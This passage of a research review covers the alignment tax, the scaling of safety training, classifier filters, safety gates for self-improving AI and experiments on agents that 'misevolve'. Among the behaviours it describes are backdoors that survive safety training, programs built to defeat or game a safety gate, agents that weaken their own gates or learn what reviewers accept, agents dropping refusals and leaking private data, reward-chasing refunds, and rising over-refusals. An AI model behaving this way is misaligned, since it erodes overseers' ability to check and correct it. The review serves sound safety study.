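Here v is the safety direction, with length 1, and Pv is its projection onto the space of skills. The tax rate is 0 if v is at right angles to every skill and 1 if v lies within that space.

Training can move the representation only a limited distance B, for example because of a KL penalty. To leave every skill unchanged, a developer can use only the part of v outside the space of skills. By Pythagoras's theorem, this part has length √(1 − τ), so the most safety available at no cost to skills is:

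B√(1 − τ)

Suppose there is one skill, with direction (1, 0), and the safety direction is (−0.32, 0.95). Then τ is about 0.1. Moving the full distance B in the safety direction gains B units of safety but lowers the skill by 0.32B. Moving the same distance in the direction (0, 1) leaves the skill unchanged and gains 0.95B units of safety, only 5% less. The safety gain possible without losing skill falls to 0.71B at τ = 0.5 and 0.32B at τ = 0.9.

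Because τ is a square, it is the same whether moving in the safety direction improves a skill or worsens it. If the safety direction were (0.32, 0.95), τ would still be 0.1, but moving that way would improve the skill. Young describes τ = 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but the equations require only that some skill changes, for better or worse.

### Which part shrinks with size

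Young's scaling law splits the tax rate into two parts:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The fixed part, τ₀, exists because some useful tasks require the same abilities as harmful ones. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for instance, both depend on working out what a reader believes. Larger models do not remove this overlap, because the tasks themselves create it.

The second part comes from crowding. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep all unrelated directions at right angles. The squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. If m′ skills have no real connection to safety, their squared overlaps add up to about m′/d.

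A model with τ₀ = 0.05, 400 unrelated skills (m′) and a width (d) of 4,000 has a tax rate of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Doubling the width to 8,000 lowers the rate to 0.10, but if the wider model also has 800 unrelated skills, the rate stays at 0.15. The second term, m′/d, shrinks toward zero only if unrelated skills grow more slowly than width. If m′ grows with the square root of d, for example, quadrupling the width halves this term.

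That condition may be hard to meet over many improvement cycles, because developers run these cycles partly to add skills. Widening a model is also expensive, since doubling the width of a standard language model with a fixed number of layers roughly quadruples its number of parameters.

The theory describes small changes to one model. After a large change, the safety and skill directions may change too, so a developer would have to remeasure them each cycle. The theory also covers only average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that must stay safe against deliberate misuse.

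### Does the theory hold up?

Young's paper makes predictions that no published work seems to have tested yet, but it shows that the theory fits several earlier results. One comes from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, which protects general skills by projection, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues did. According to Young, that method lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young does not count these fits as evidence, because any theory that lets the trade-off vary smoothly from none to total would fit them too.

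A real test would measure the tax on each skill in models of several widths. If the tax kept falling towards zero as width increased, crowding would be the likely cause. If it levelled off above zero, the likely cause would be a real overlap between the skill and safety.

Other results are relevant to parts of the theory. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that one form of preference training hardly affected a model's ability to extract information, slightly reduced its ability to produce structured data, and severely damaged its performance on a routing task. Different tax rates for different skills would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, such as a mismatch in answer format. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) also attributes the loss of skills in fine-tuning to interference between crowded features.

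Other work challenges the idea of a distinct safety direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about regions of a model's parameters, and points out that a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it. If safety and usefulness overlap this much, τ may be large, or a single direction may be a poor description of safety.

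### The effort needed to make larger models safe

A developer also pays for safety in training effort. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how this effort changes with size, using the formula:

B(N) = a × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters and B(N) is the computing power needed to bring one kind of failure below a fixed target. (This B is unrelated to Young's.) If a developer's total budget grows in proportion to N, safety's share falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. At α = 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much safety training, so the share falls by about 70%.

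Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but went only up to 14 billion in the backdoor tests. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A run counted as a success only if the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

| Failure | Target rate | α | Does effort grow more slowly than size? |
|---|---|---|---|
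| Choosing false answers | 10% or less | −0.05 | Yes |
| Stating risky preferences, such as seeking power | 5% or less | 0.48 | Yes |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% or less | 0.83 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 10% or less | 1.01 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% or less | No estimate | Undetermined |

The two clear results are weaker than they look. Before correction, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest was already close to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, α for false answers rose to 0.57, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify.

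The advantage also shrank in larger models. For risky preferences, a curved fit gave a local α of about 0.99 for the 72-billion-parameter model, and at that value the safety share of the budget would stop falling.

One possible reason for such a rise is that the total cost combines problems whose costs grow at different rates. Suppose one problem initially costs 10 units and grows with model size N as N^0.5, while another costs 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. At first the second adds little to the total, and the safety share of the budget falls as the model grows. When the model is 100 times larger, the first problem costs 100 units and the second 251, and from then on the share rises. A developer who had tested only small models would have predicted that the share would keep falling.

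The backdoor results show that fixing a problem depends heavily on finding it first. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale did not count the effort of finding failures, which could be the larger part of the total.

### Cheaper safety filters

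Better methods can reduce the drawbacks of safety measures without requiring a larger model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous content. The filters learn from artificial examples based on written rules. These rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop in refusals.

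The two refusal figures are not fully comparable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the 0.38% as the older system's refusal rate on real traffic, rather than as an increase. They also rebuilt the older design and compared it with three newer ones:

| System | Extra computing, relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts |
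|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, much less than 87%. The saving in computing is closer to the reported figure. The older design added 23.7% to computing, and the final system needs 3.5% of that extra, or about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. Safety seems to have improved at the same time, although the last figure in the table is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

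Most of the reduction in computation comes from using a very light check on most conversations. The final system starts with a probe, a simple formula that checks Claude's internal representations for signs of danger. Claude already computes these representations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

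If the probe finds something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything by itself. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the larger classifier does roughly an eighteenth of the work it would do if it checked everything. A newer classifier model and more efficient software reduced computation by about another factor of three.

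The average refusal rate of one query in 2,000 may understate how often some users are refused. When tested by itself, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist could be refused much more often than average. But the filters do not change the model's parameters, so they cannot make the model worse at chemistry, and a developer can switch them off for its own research.

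Safety training has also become less damaging to capability in some tests. *EOPSA* (2026) reports a method that raised the average safety score of Qwen3-14B from 80% to 99% and lowered its average reasoning score by only 0.5 points. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 6.6%, so some of the damage may now appear as unnecessary refusals instead of lower reasoning scores.

AI systems can now look for such methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave them ten kinds of failure to fix, and checked for lost skill only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. It warns that the resulting methods may harm other abilities. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a later improvement cycle.

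### Can safety make a model more capable?

A safety technique has a negative alignment tax if it makes a model more capable than it would otherwise be. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF already does this, making leading models less toxic and much better at tasks and conversation. All the major AI companies use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment and would have no reason to use it if it only made their models worse.

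Some safety requirements are also part of doing a task well, as they were for Wu and colleagues' pouring and stacking robots. In Young's terms, safety pointed towards the skill in those tasks. If a technique could make general AI systems both safer and more capable, developers would have to adopt it to stay competitive, whatever they thought about safety. According to the post, developers might still face some trade-offs, but they would start from systems that were already safer and more capable.

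Its other examples are less convincing. It cites OpenAI's o1 model as showing that rewarding each step of reasoning improves both skill and safety, but a commenter points out that OpenAI had not confirmed using such rewards. The post also proposes building something like human empathy into AI systems, but as a research direction rather than a result.

Whether the tax on RLHF is negative depends on the comparison. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on a set of useful tasks. RLHF for helpfulness alone raises the score to 80, and RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness raises it to 78. The safer model then scores 28 points higher than the pretrained model but 2 points lower than the helpful-only model. One commenter argues that the second comparison is the right one, because asking raters to ignore harmlessness would probably not make a model less capable. It is also the comparison that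 matters to a developer tempted to skip harmlessness training, since that developer could still use RLHF for helpfulness alone.

Another commenter distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on capability from the gap between the nearest safe system and the nearest dangerous one. For example, developers might be 10 years away from a dangerous AI system powerful enough to transform society and 14 years away from a safe one. A new alignment technique then shortens these times to 8 and 11 years. The technique has raised capability overall, so its alignment tax is negative by the average measure, but the dangerous system is still three years closer than the safe one. If the technique had helped the dangerous project more than the safe one, cutting the times to 7 and 12 years, the gap would have grown from four years to five.

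The post's reply accepts this distinction and argues for techniques whose capability and safety gains are inseparable, so that a careless developer could not take only the capability. RLHF does not clearly meet that standard because, as another critic notes, people can use it to train a model to remove spam or to write it.

RLHF also rewards behaviour that looks good to the people judging it, so a model can score well and still have faults they never see. In Canale's tests, models kept their backdoors after safety training. A developer who did not know about the trigger could have concluded that the training had made them safe with little loss of capability.

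## Can improvement continue if every change must pass a safety test?

A safety test can pass an unsafe model, as it would have with Canale's surviving backdoors. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this error may be tolerable for a single change, but over many thousands of changes, the test will probably let some unsafe ones through. A stricter test makes fewer of these errors but also rejects more harmless changes. Recent theoretical work examines how long improvement can continue under this trade-off.

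### Limited risk and unlimited progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, models a system that proposes one change to itself at each step n. A safety gate accepts or rejects it. The false acceptance rate δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and the true positive rate TPRₙ is the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

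- The total risk, δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …, stays finite.
- The total of the true positive rates, TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + …, grows without limit.

If δₙ stayed at 0.001, a system that kept proposing unsafe changes would eventually get one accepted. If δₙ is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the rates add up to about 0.64, and a gate with independent errors would have a 50% chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even if every proposal were unsafe. The second condition excludes gates that stay safe by eventually rejecting everything.

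### Why a classifier accepts fewer and fewer changes

Many gates are classifiers, which take some measurements of a change and predict whether it is safe. Suppose the gate gives each change a score. Unsafe changes average 0 and safe ones average 1, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scrivens calls the distance between the averages, in standard deviations, the separation, so here it is 1. The gate accepts every change that scores above some threshold:

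| Threshold | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

Raising the threshold makes an accepted change more likely to be safe, but it also makes acceptances rare.

The proof uses the ratio w, which is the probability of a score for a safe change divided by its probability for an unsafe one. The true positive rate equals δₙ times the average of w over the unsafe changes that the gate accepts. A stricter gate raises this average, to about 87 in the last row of the table. But the two kinds of change overlap, so very high values of w are rare among unsafe changes, and the average cannot rise fast enough to make up for the fall in δₙ. A standard result called Hölder's inequality turns this into a limit:

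TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β depend on the overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. For a separation of 1, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 work. With δₙ = 1/(n + 1)², the true positive rate is then at most 2.72/(n + 1)^(4/3). These limits add up to about 7, so on average the gate would accept at most about seven safe changes, however long the system ran. Scrivens proves that this total is finite whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1.

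A developer can avoid this result by reducing the risk more slowly. If δₙ falls like 1/(n × (log n)²), the total risk is still finite, but the limits on TPRₙ now add up to infinity, and the best classifier can satisfy both conditions. So the theorem does not prove that a classifier must eventually stop accepting changes.

### A million steps

A classifier can still end up accepting very few changes. Suppose a developer plans a million steps and allows a total risk of 1. Scrivens shows that the best plan is to divide the risk equally, so δ is one in a million at every step. With a separation of 1, the classifier accepts about 87 of every million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. A verifier that can do this for half of the safe changes would accept about 500,000 per million.

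Both figures assume that every proposal is safe. If only half are safe, the figures fall to about 44 and 250,000. A total risk of 1 is also fairly permissive, since it would allow one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe.

The classifier's total acceptances never stop growing, but the growth is very slow. The total is about 33 for 10,000 steps, so a hundred times as many steps yields fewer than three times as many acceptances. In this model, the safety gate mainly slows improvement and does not cap it.

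Counting accepted changes can be misleading, however, because changes differ in size. If each of the 87 changes improved capability by 1%, together they would multiply it by about 2.4, while the 500,000 changes would multiply it by only about 1.6 if each improved it by 0.0001%. In the model, a safe change counts as progress even if it does not improve the system.

### Better tests

The figure of 87 also depends on the separation never improving. The same calculation gives almost 40,000 acceptances with a separation of 3 and about 600,000 with a separation of 5, which is more than with the verifier. A developer could raise the separation from 1 to 5 by averaging 25 independent scores for each change. That would not work if all 25 tests missed the same backdoor, because their errors would not be independent.

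*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that collects fresh evidence for each change. The gate tests whether a change improves an average score, but the same method could apply to a safety score. If the total error budget is 5%, for example, the gate allows the k-th test an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

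For scores between 0 and 1, one version of the test needs at most about this many examples:

(2/μ²) × (√log(1/αₖ) + √log(1/q))²

Here μ is the true improvement and q is the chance of wrongly rejecting it. When μ is 0.1 and q is 10%, the first test needs about 2,400 examples and the millionth needs about 9,900. When μ is 0.05, even the first test needs about 9,500. Halving the improvement therefore raises the number of examples needed almost as much as making the gate strict enough for a million tests. If improvements shrink as a system gets better, testing them could take up more and more of each cycle.

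According to *PACE* (2026), current self-modifying agents choose changes by their benchmark scores and do not treat acceptance as a statistical decision. This is risky because some of the higher scores are due to luck. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical method. When they kept every change that looked better on eight test examples, 76.5% of the series included at least one accepted change that did not help or did harm.

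Fresh evidence does not guarantee progress either. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a gate with a similar error budget and warns that the gate may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

The theorem also assumes that neither safe nor unsafe proposals change in character over the series. Scrivens extends it to proposals that do change, as long as the two kinds never become too easy to tell apart and the risk falls faster. In practice, a more capable system might propose changes that are easier to check, or it might learn which unsafe changes pass the test.

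### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens's verifier applies the rule behind SafeOpt's reachable safe set to a system's parameters. If the system has a safety margin of m, the verifier accepts every change smaller than m/L and rejects all others, where L is the most that a parameter change of size 1 can shift a robot's path. If L is correct, the verifier never accepts an unsafe change, but this guarantee covers only the situations used to measure the margin.

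In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) compared this verifier with 18 classifiers on a simulated robot's controller with 240 parameters. One classifier accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42.

All 18 gates failed the two conditions, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Most used a fixed rule, so there was no reason to expect their false acceptance rates to fall. They also generally judged a change from the controller's parameters, without data on how the robot moved. When Scrivens gave three other gates full access to simulations, two accepted no unsafe changes. This took far more computation than checking the ball, which only requires measuring a distance.

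The size of the changes also affected how many the verifier accepted. It accepted none at the size Scrivens used for the classifiers, but all 500 when the changes were about 30 times smaller.

A single ball also limits how far the system can improve. In another test, Scrivens aimed each of 200 changes at better performance. The verifier accepted them all, but performance rose by only 2.95% before the controller neared the edge of the ball. The system could keep making safe changes inside the ball forever, and so meet both of Scrivens's conditions, without improving much further.

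To go further, the developer can run a full safety check on the improved system and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens did this ten times on each of three tasks:

| Task | Average improvement | Safety margin in one run, first to last ball |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moving around obstacles | 10.4% | 0.357 to 0.050 |
| Robot arm reaching for a target | 4.31 points of reward | 2.88 to 5.61 |
| Robot arm with obstacles added | 3.21 points of reward | 0.046 to 0.001 |

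The margin grew in the second task because Scrivens defined a safe arm as one that earned enough reward, so better performance made the arm safer and the balls larger. With obstacles, however, better performance brought the arm closer to the safety limit. In the run shown, safety became a binding constraint, and the reward stopped improving after the sixth ball. The last ball's radius was about a seventeenth of the first's.

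One of the five runs with obstacles also accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. A correct value of L would have ruled this out, but Scrivens had estimated L from samples.

### Verifying language models

L is much harder to find when the system being changed is a language model. Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it. The estimated true positive rate was 0.352.

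"Safe" here meant only that the model did not become more than twice as bad at predicting text, so the test measured skill, not harmful behaviour. The experiment also did not really test the formula for the ball's radius, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, while the formula gives about 97 with the estimated margin and L.

A larger test used Qwen2.5-7B, with a new safety check each time fine-tuning left the current ball. Of the 200 training steps, 79% stayed inside the ball, so the full check ran only 42 times. The model passed every check, but each used only ten harmful prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model passed 98% of the prompts, too few to count as safe. A gate that accepted only safe changes should have prevented this.

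Scrivens also derived a formula for L that does not depend on sampling. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, this formula allows only about 2.3 training steps inside each ball. The developer would have to repeat the full safety check every two or three steps, so even a sound verifier could make each cycle much slower.

### A change that defeats the gate

Scrivens's limit on classifiers comes from overlapping measurements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies even if the gate can read a proposed system's entire code. They treat both the system and the gate as computer programs and show that no gate that must finish running and answer yes or no can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

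To see why, suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. Someone now proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to install this replacement.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Suppose a replacement program scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting it brings no improvement and rejecting it misses a real one, so the gate makes a mistake either way. The program needs access to its own full description, and a classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The same construction works for safety, with a program that is safe if the gate rejects it and unsafe if the gate accepts it.

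An AI agent could try something similar without an exact copy of the gate, by asking the reviewing model for an opinion in advance or learning from earlier decisions what the reviewer accepts. Hiding the gate makes this harder, but a program that defeats it still exists. Making the gate's decisions random does not remove the problem either. If a random gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, a program could calculate the gate's acceptance probability over all possible coin flips and always give the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

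Moser and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover gates that include human input. The theorem also does not limit how far a system can improve. A gate that requires a formal proof of each improvement never accepts a bad change. It misses infinitely many good changes but may still accept a long series of others. It changes where improvement ends only if every route to a better system includes a change that cannot be proved to be an improvement.

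### When the score rises and the system gets worse

If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and fails any that haven't finished, it can't run forever on a candidate that contains the gate itself. Such a candidate must first run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so it fails. If the list of proposals is also finite, the gate can check them all and find an improvement whenever the list contains one.

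But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that raises this score in every round while the true score falls. In this small version, the system has six tasks. It starts by solving all of them correctly, but too slowly for the test:

| Round | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
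| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. The gate records the gain but not the loss, because the task that broke was already counted as a failure for being slow. This can happen without any program exploiting the gate. A safety test could miss a loss in the same way if harm appeared only after the test ended.

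A longer test would reveal the drift. Moser and colleagues recommend using short tests in each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If the developer has kept the original system, they can undo the loss by going back to it, though this causes a delay.

### Limiting how flexible the system can become

Self-modification can also weaken the link between a system's test results and its performance on new examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* through capacity, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For yes-or-no questions, they measure capacity as the largest number of examples on which the family can match every possible set of answers.

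Suppose a system separates yes from no with a polynomial of degree d in one variable. Such polynomials have a capacity of d + 1. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any answers to ten examples, even random ones, so a perfect score on those ten doesn't show whether the system will get the next example right. If the system can raise the degree whenever doing so improves its score on old data, it can keep improving that score without learning anything useful.

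Ordinary learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner will probably come close to the best model in the family it chooses from, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when a system modifies itself if and only if all the models the system could reach, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting each family separately is not enough, because a system that can choose among infinitely many families may be able to match any set of answers, even if each family contains only one model.

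This guarantee covers the worst case, so learning may still succeed without it. Large neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts.

The paper proposes a Two-Gate rule to keep the guarantee. The system accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Validation:** the error on separate test data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for the test's inaccuracy and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.
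- **Capacity:** the new model belongs to a fixed collection of models whose total capacity is at most K.

With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ.

### How a capacity cap changes the endpoint

The Two-Gate rule also limits the number of accepted changes to:

(starting error − lowest error under the cap) / τ

Suppose the system starts with an error of 30%, the best model under the cap has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point. The system can accept at most 20 changes, and its error can never fall below 10%. If a more flexible model could reach 4%, the cap keeps the error at least 6 points above that, no matter how many cycles are run. If the best model of all lies under the cap, the cap does not raise the lowest error the system can reach, and it may help by preventing the system from fitting noise.

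The validation test can stop progress even earlier. If ε is also 1 point, the measured error must fall by 3 points. The measurements before and after a change can each be wrong by 1 point, so a change is certain to pass only if it truly reduces the error by at least 5 points. A system with an error of 14% could therefore get stuck there, even though an error of 10% is possible.

More test data makes ε smaller and lets smaller improvements through. Raising the cap has the opposite effect. Up to constants and a small correction, ε is √(K/n), where K is the cap and n is the number of test examples, so a cap ten times higher needs ten times as much test data to keep ε the same.

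Requiring each change to improve performance by a minimum amount can limit how far an agent improves, even without a cap on its capacity. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers agents whose performance ranges from 0 to 1. If each accepted change must improve performance by at least 0.02, a gate that reliably enforces this rule cannot accept any change once performance exceeds 0.98.

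Wang and colleagues let the cap depend on the amount of training data. A developer who collects more data can raise the cap and move the endpoint, so a cap that rises quickly enough may only delay progress. However, each new cap needs its own guarantee, and the developer must set the cap before looking at the test data.

The system must also be unable to weaken the gate. A change that raised the cap or lowered the required improvement could look attractive because it would allow more changes later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) therefore recommends keeping the gate outside what the system can modify. It also proposes a minimum level of correctability, so the gate would reject a change that made the system respond too weakly to later correction.

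A small artificial classification task illustrated the idea, with a cap on the total amount of training instead of the model's capacity. The cap did not reduce accuracy, which was 91.7% with it and 91.5% without it. A fixed amount of corrective training then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 points with the cap and 0.44 points without it. However, this 0.06-point difference in correctability was much smaller than the variation in the results.

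## What have experiments with repeated improvement found?

Most experiments with repeated improvement let a system improve for many rounds with no safety requirement and then test whether it is still safe. A few run the same process with and without a constraint, which also shows how much the constraint reduces capability.

The kind of improvement matters when comparing experiments. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. In local improvement, a system revises its work on one task and keeps nothing afterwards. In persistent adaptation, changes carry over to later tasks. In recursive development, the system also changes the procedure that produces or approves its future updates. Nearly all the experiments so far involve persistent adaptation.

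### Improving without a safety requirement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour nobody intended. They tested several models that had trained on their own output. Some were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between making up coding problems and solving them. Another was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on planning tasks that a model had generated.

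The team measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests, including requests for malicious code, before and after this training. Every model became less safe. To see when this happened, the team also ran Absolute Zero on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten. Safety declined gradually through the run, even though the problems the models made for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

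The weakening of safety may not be specific to self-training. Earlier research found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, and the study did not include matching models trained on human-written coding problems for comparison. Some of the Qwen models had also only been pretrained, so they had no chatbot safety training that self-training could weaken.

An agent can become less safe even when its parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent write down lessons from its past work for three rounds. They also let another system rearrange the steps it used to write code for 20 rounds, keeping the arrangement that scored best. Both then faced requests for malicious code:

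| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Attacks succeeded before | Attacks succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Order of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the new order of steps, the system wrote three solutions and then combined them in a final step that tended to favor the most detailed one. For a request to write malware, the most detailed solution could also be the most dangerous, even though the new order looked harmless.

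Safety can also collapse suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, an agent stayed about as safe as it was at the start until round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A developer who tested the agent only at round 50 would have missed the problem.

Other experiments suggest that losses of safety tend to last. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on seven language models gathered experience on simulated websites. Attacks on the agents succeeded more often over time, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety.

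Small changes in refusal rates are less reliable. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the same test of 50 harmful requests three times on the same saved models, with four attempts per request. The measured change in refusals after self-training was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. A change of a few points could easily be noise, but the 45-point fall in the coding agent's refusals is much too large to dismiss that way.

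### Did the self-improvement cause the failures?

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-improving agent with a copy that never changed itself. A before-and-after test alone does not show whether an agent failed because of its own changes or because the test was hard.

The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to simulated email, calendars, and health and financial records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent did five ordinary tasks and could use the feedback to rewrite one part of itself: its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The team then blocked further changes and gave the agent five new tasks that tested its safety. One agent built a tool that hid private details only on request, when hiding them should have been the default.

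Across three language models, the self-improving agents completed 47% of the 720 safety-test tasks, compared with 36% for the unchanged copies. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of those tasks (44%), while the copies never did.

The unchanged copies failed none of the tests largely because of how the team chose the tests. It began with tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version that only the self-improving agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts in this search, the self-improving agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged copies failed 24% of the time. The self-improving agent alone failed 514 test versions and the copy alone failed 242, so the agents' changes sometimes prevented failures too.

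The 8-point difference is a better estimate of the effect than 44, but it is probably still too high for ordinary use because the search was designed to find tests that would produce a difference. The comparison also measures the combined effect of all of an agent's changes. To attribute the effect to one tool, the researchers would need a copy of the agent that differed only in that tool.

Das and colleagues also tried leaving the agents' changes in place and adding a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning and blocked answers that looked dangerous. In a test with Kimi K2.5, the monitor blocked 56 of 79 harmful answers and 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the fault was inside a tool, since the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked private information.

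### When safety work has to be repeated

If each improvement cycle makes a model less safe, the developer has to repair its safety every time, and each repair may take time or make the model less capable. A repair may also restore only part of the lost safety. Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute Zero models extra safety training after its self-improvement, but its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-improvement. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

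Some faults survive further improvement on good data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a system that could edit its own improvement procedure. Researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that rewarded skipping a standard website security check. The system wrote this shortcut into its instructions, and later versions inherited it. They kept producing insecure code even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

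### Checking answers in every cycle

A developer can enforce safety requirements throughout the improvement cycles instead of repairing the system afterwards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAHOO* with Qwen3-8B for up to 20 cycles. Their 189 tasks were divided equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions.

In each cycle, the model answers a question, and software scores the answer and checks it against a list of rules. For example, programs must be valid code without hard-coded answers, and factual answers must not contain made-up information. The model then gets a prompt to improve its answer, along with a list of any rules it broke.

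The software also measures drift, using the difference between the current answer and the first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part is zero if nothing has changed. "Distribution" compares the model's recent answers, as a group, with its original ones. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights using answers that people had labelled as drifting or not, and chose a limit of 0.44. An answer that scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 on the four parts would have a drift of 0.42, just within the limit.

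A cycle can end the process in any of these ways:

- Quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The answer satisfies none of the rules.
- Drift exceeds the limit.
- The estimated risk of falling well below the best earlier score is too high.
- The process reaches the maximum number of cycles.

Quality rose on all three kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | First answer | Final answer | Average drift | Rules satisfied |
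|---|---|---|---|---|
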